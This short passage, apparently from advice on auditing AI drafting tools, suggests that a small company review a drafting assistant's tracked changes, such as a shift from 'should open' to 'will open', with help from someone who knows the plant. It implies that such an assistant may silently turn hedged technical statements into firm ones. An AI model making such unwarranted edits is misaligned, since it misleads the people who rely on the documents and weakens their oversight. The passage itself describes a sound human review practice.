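A small company that can't afford a full audit could start by reviewing the drafting assistant's tracked changes. Someone who knows the plant can tell in a few seconds whether a change from "should open" to "will open" is justified.
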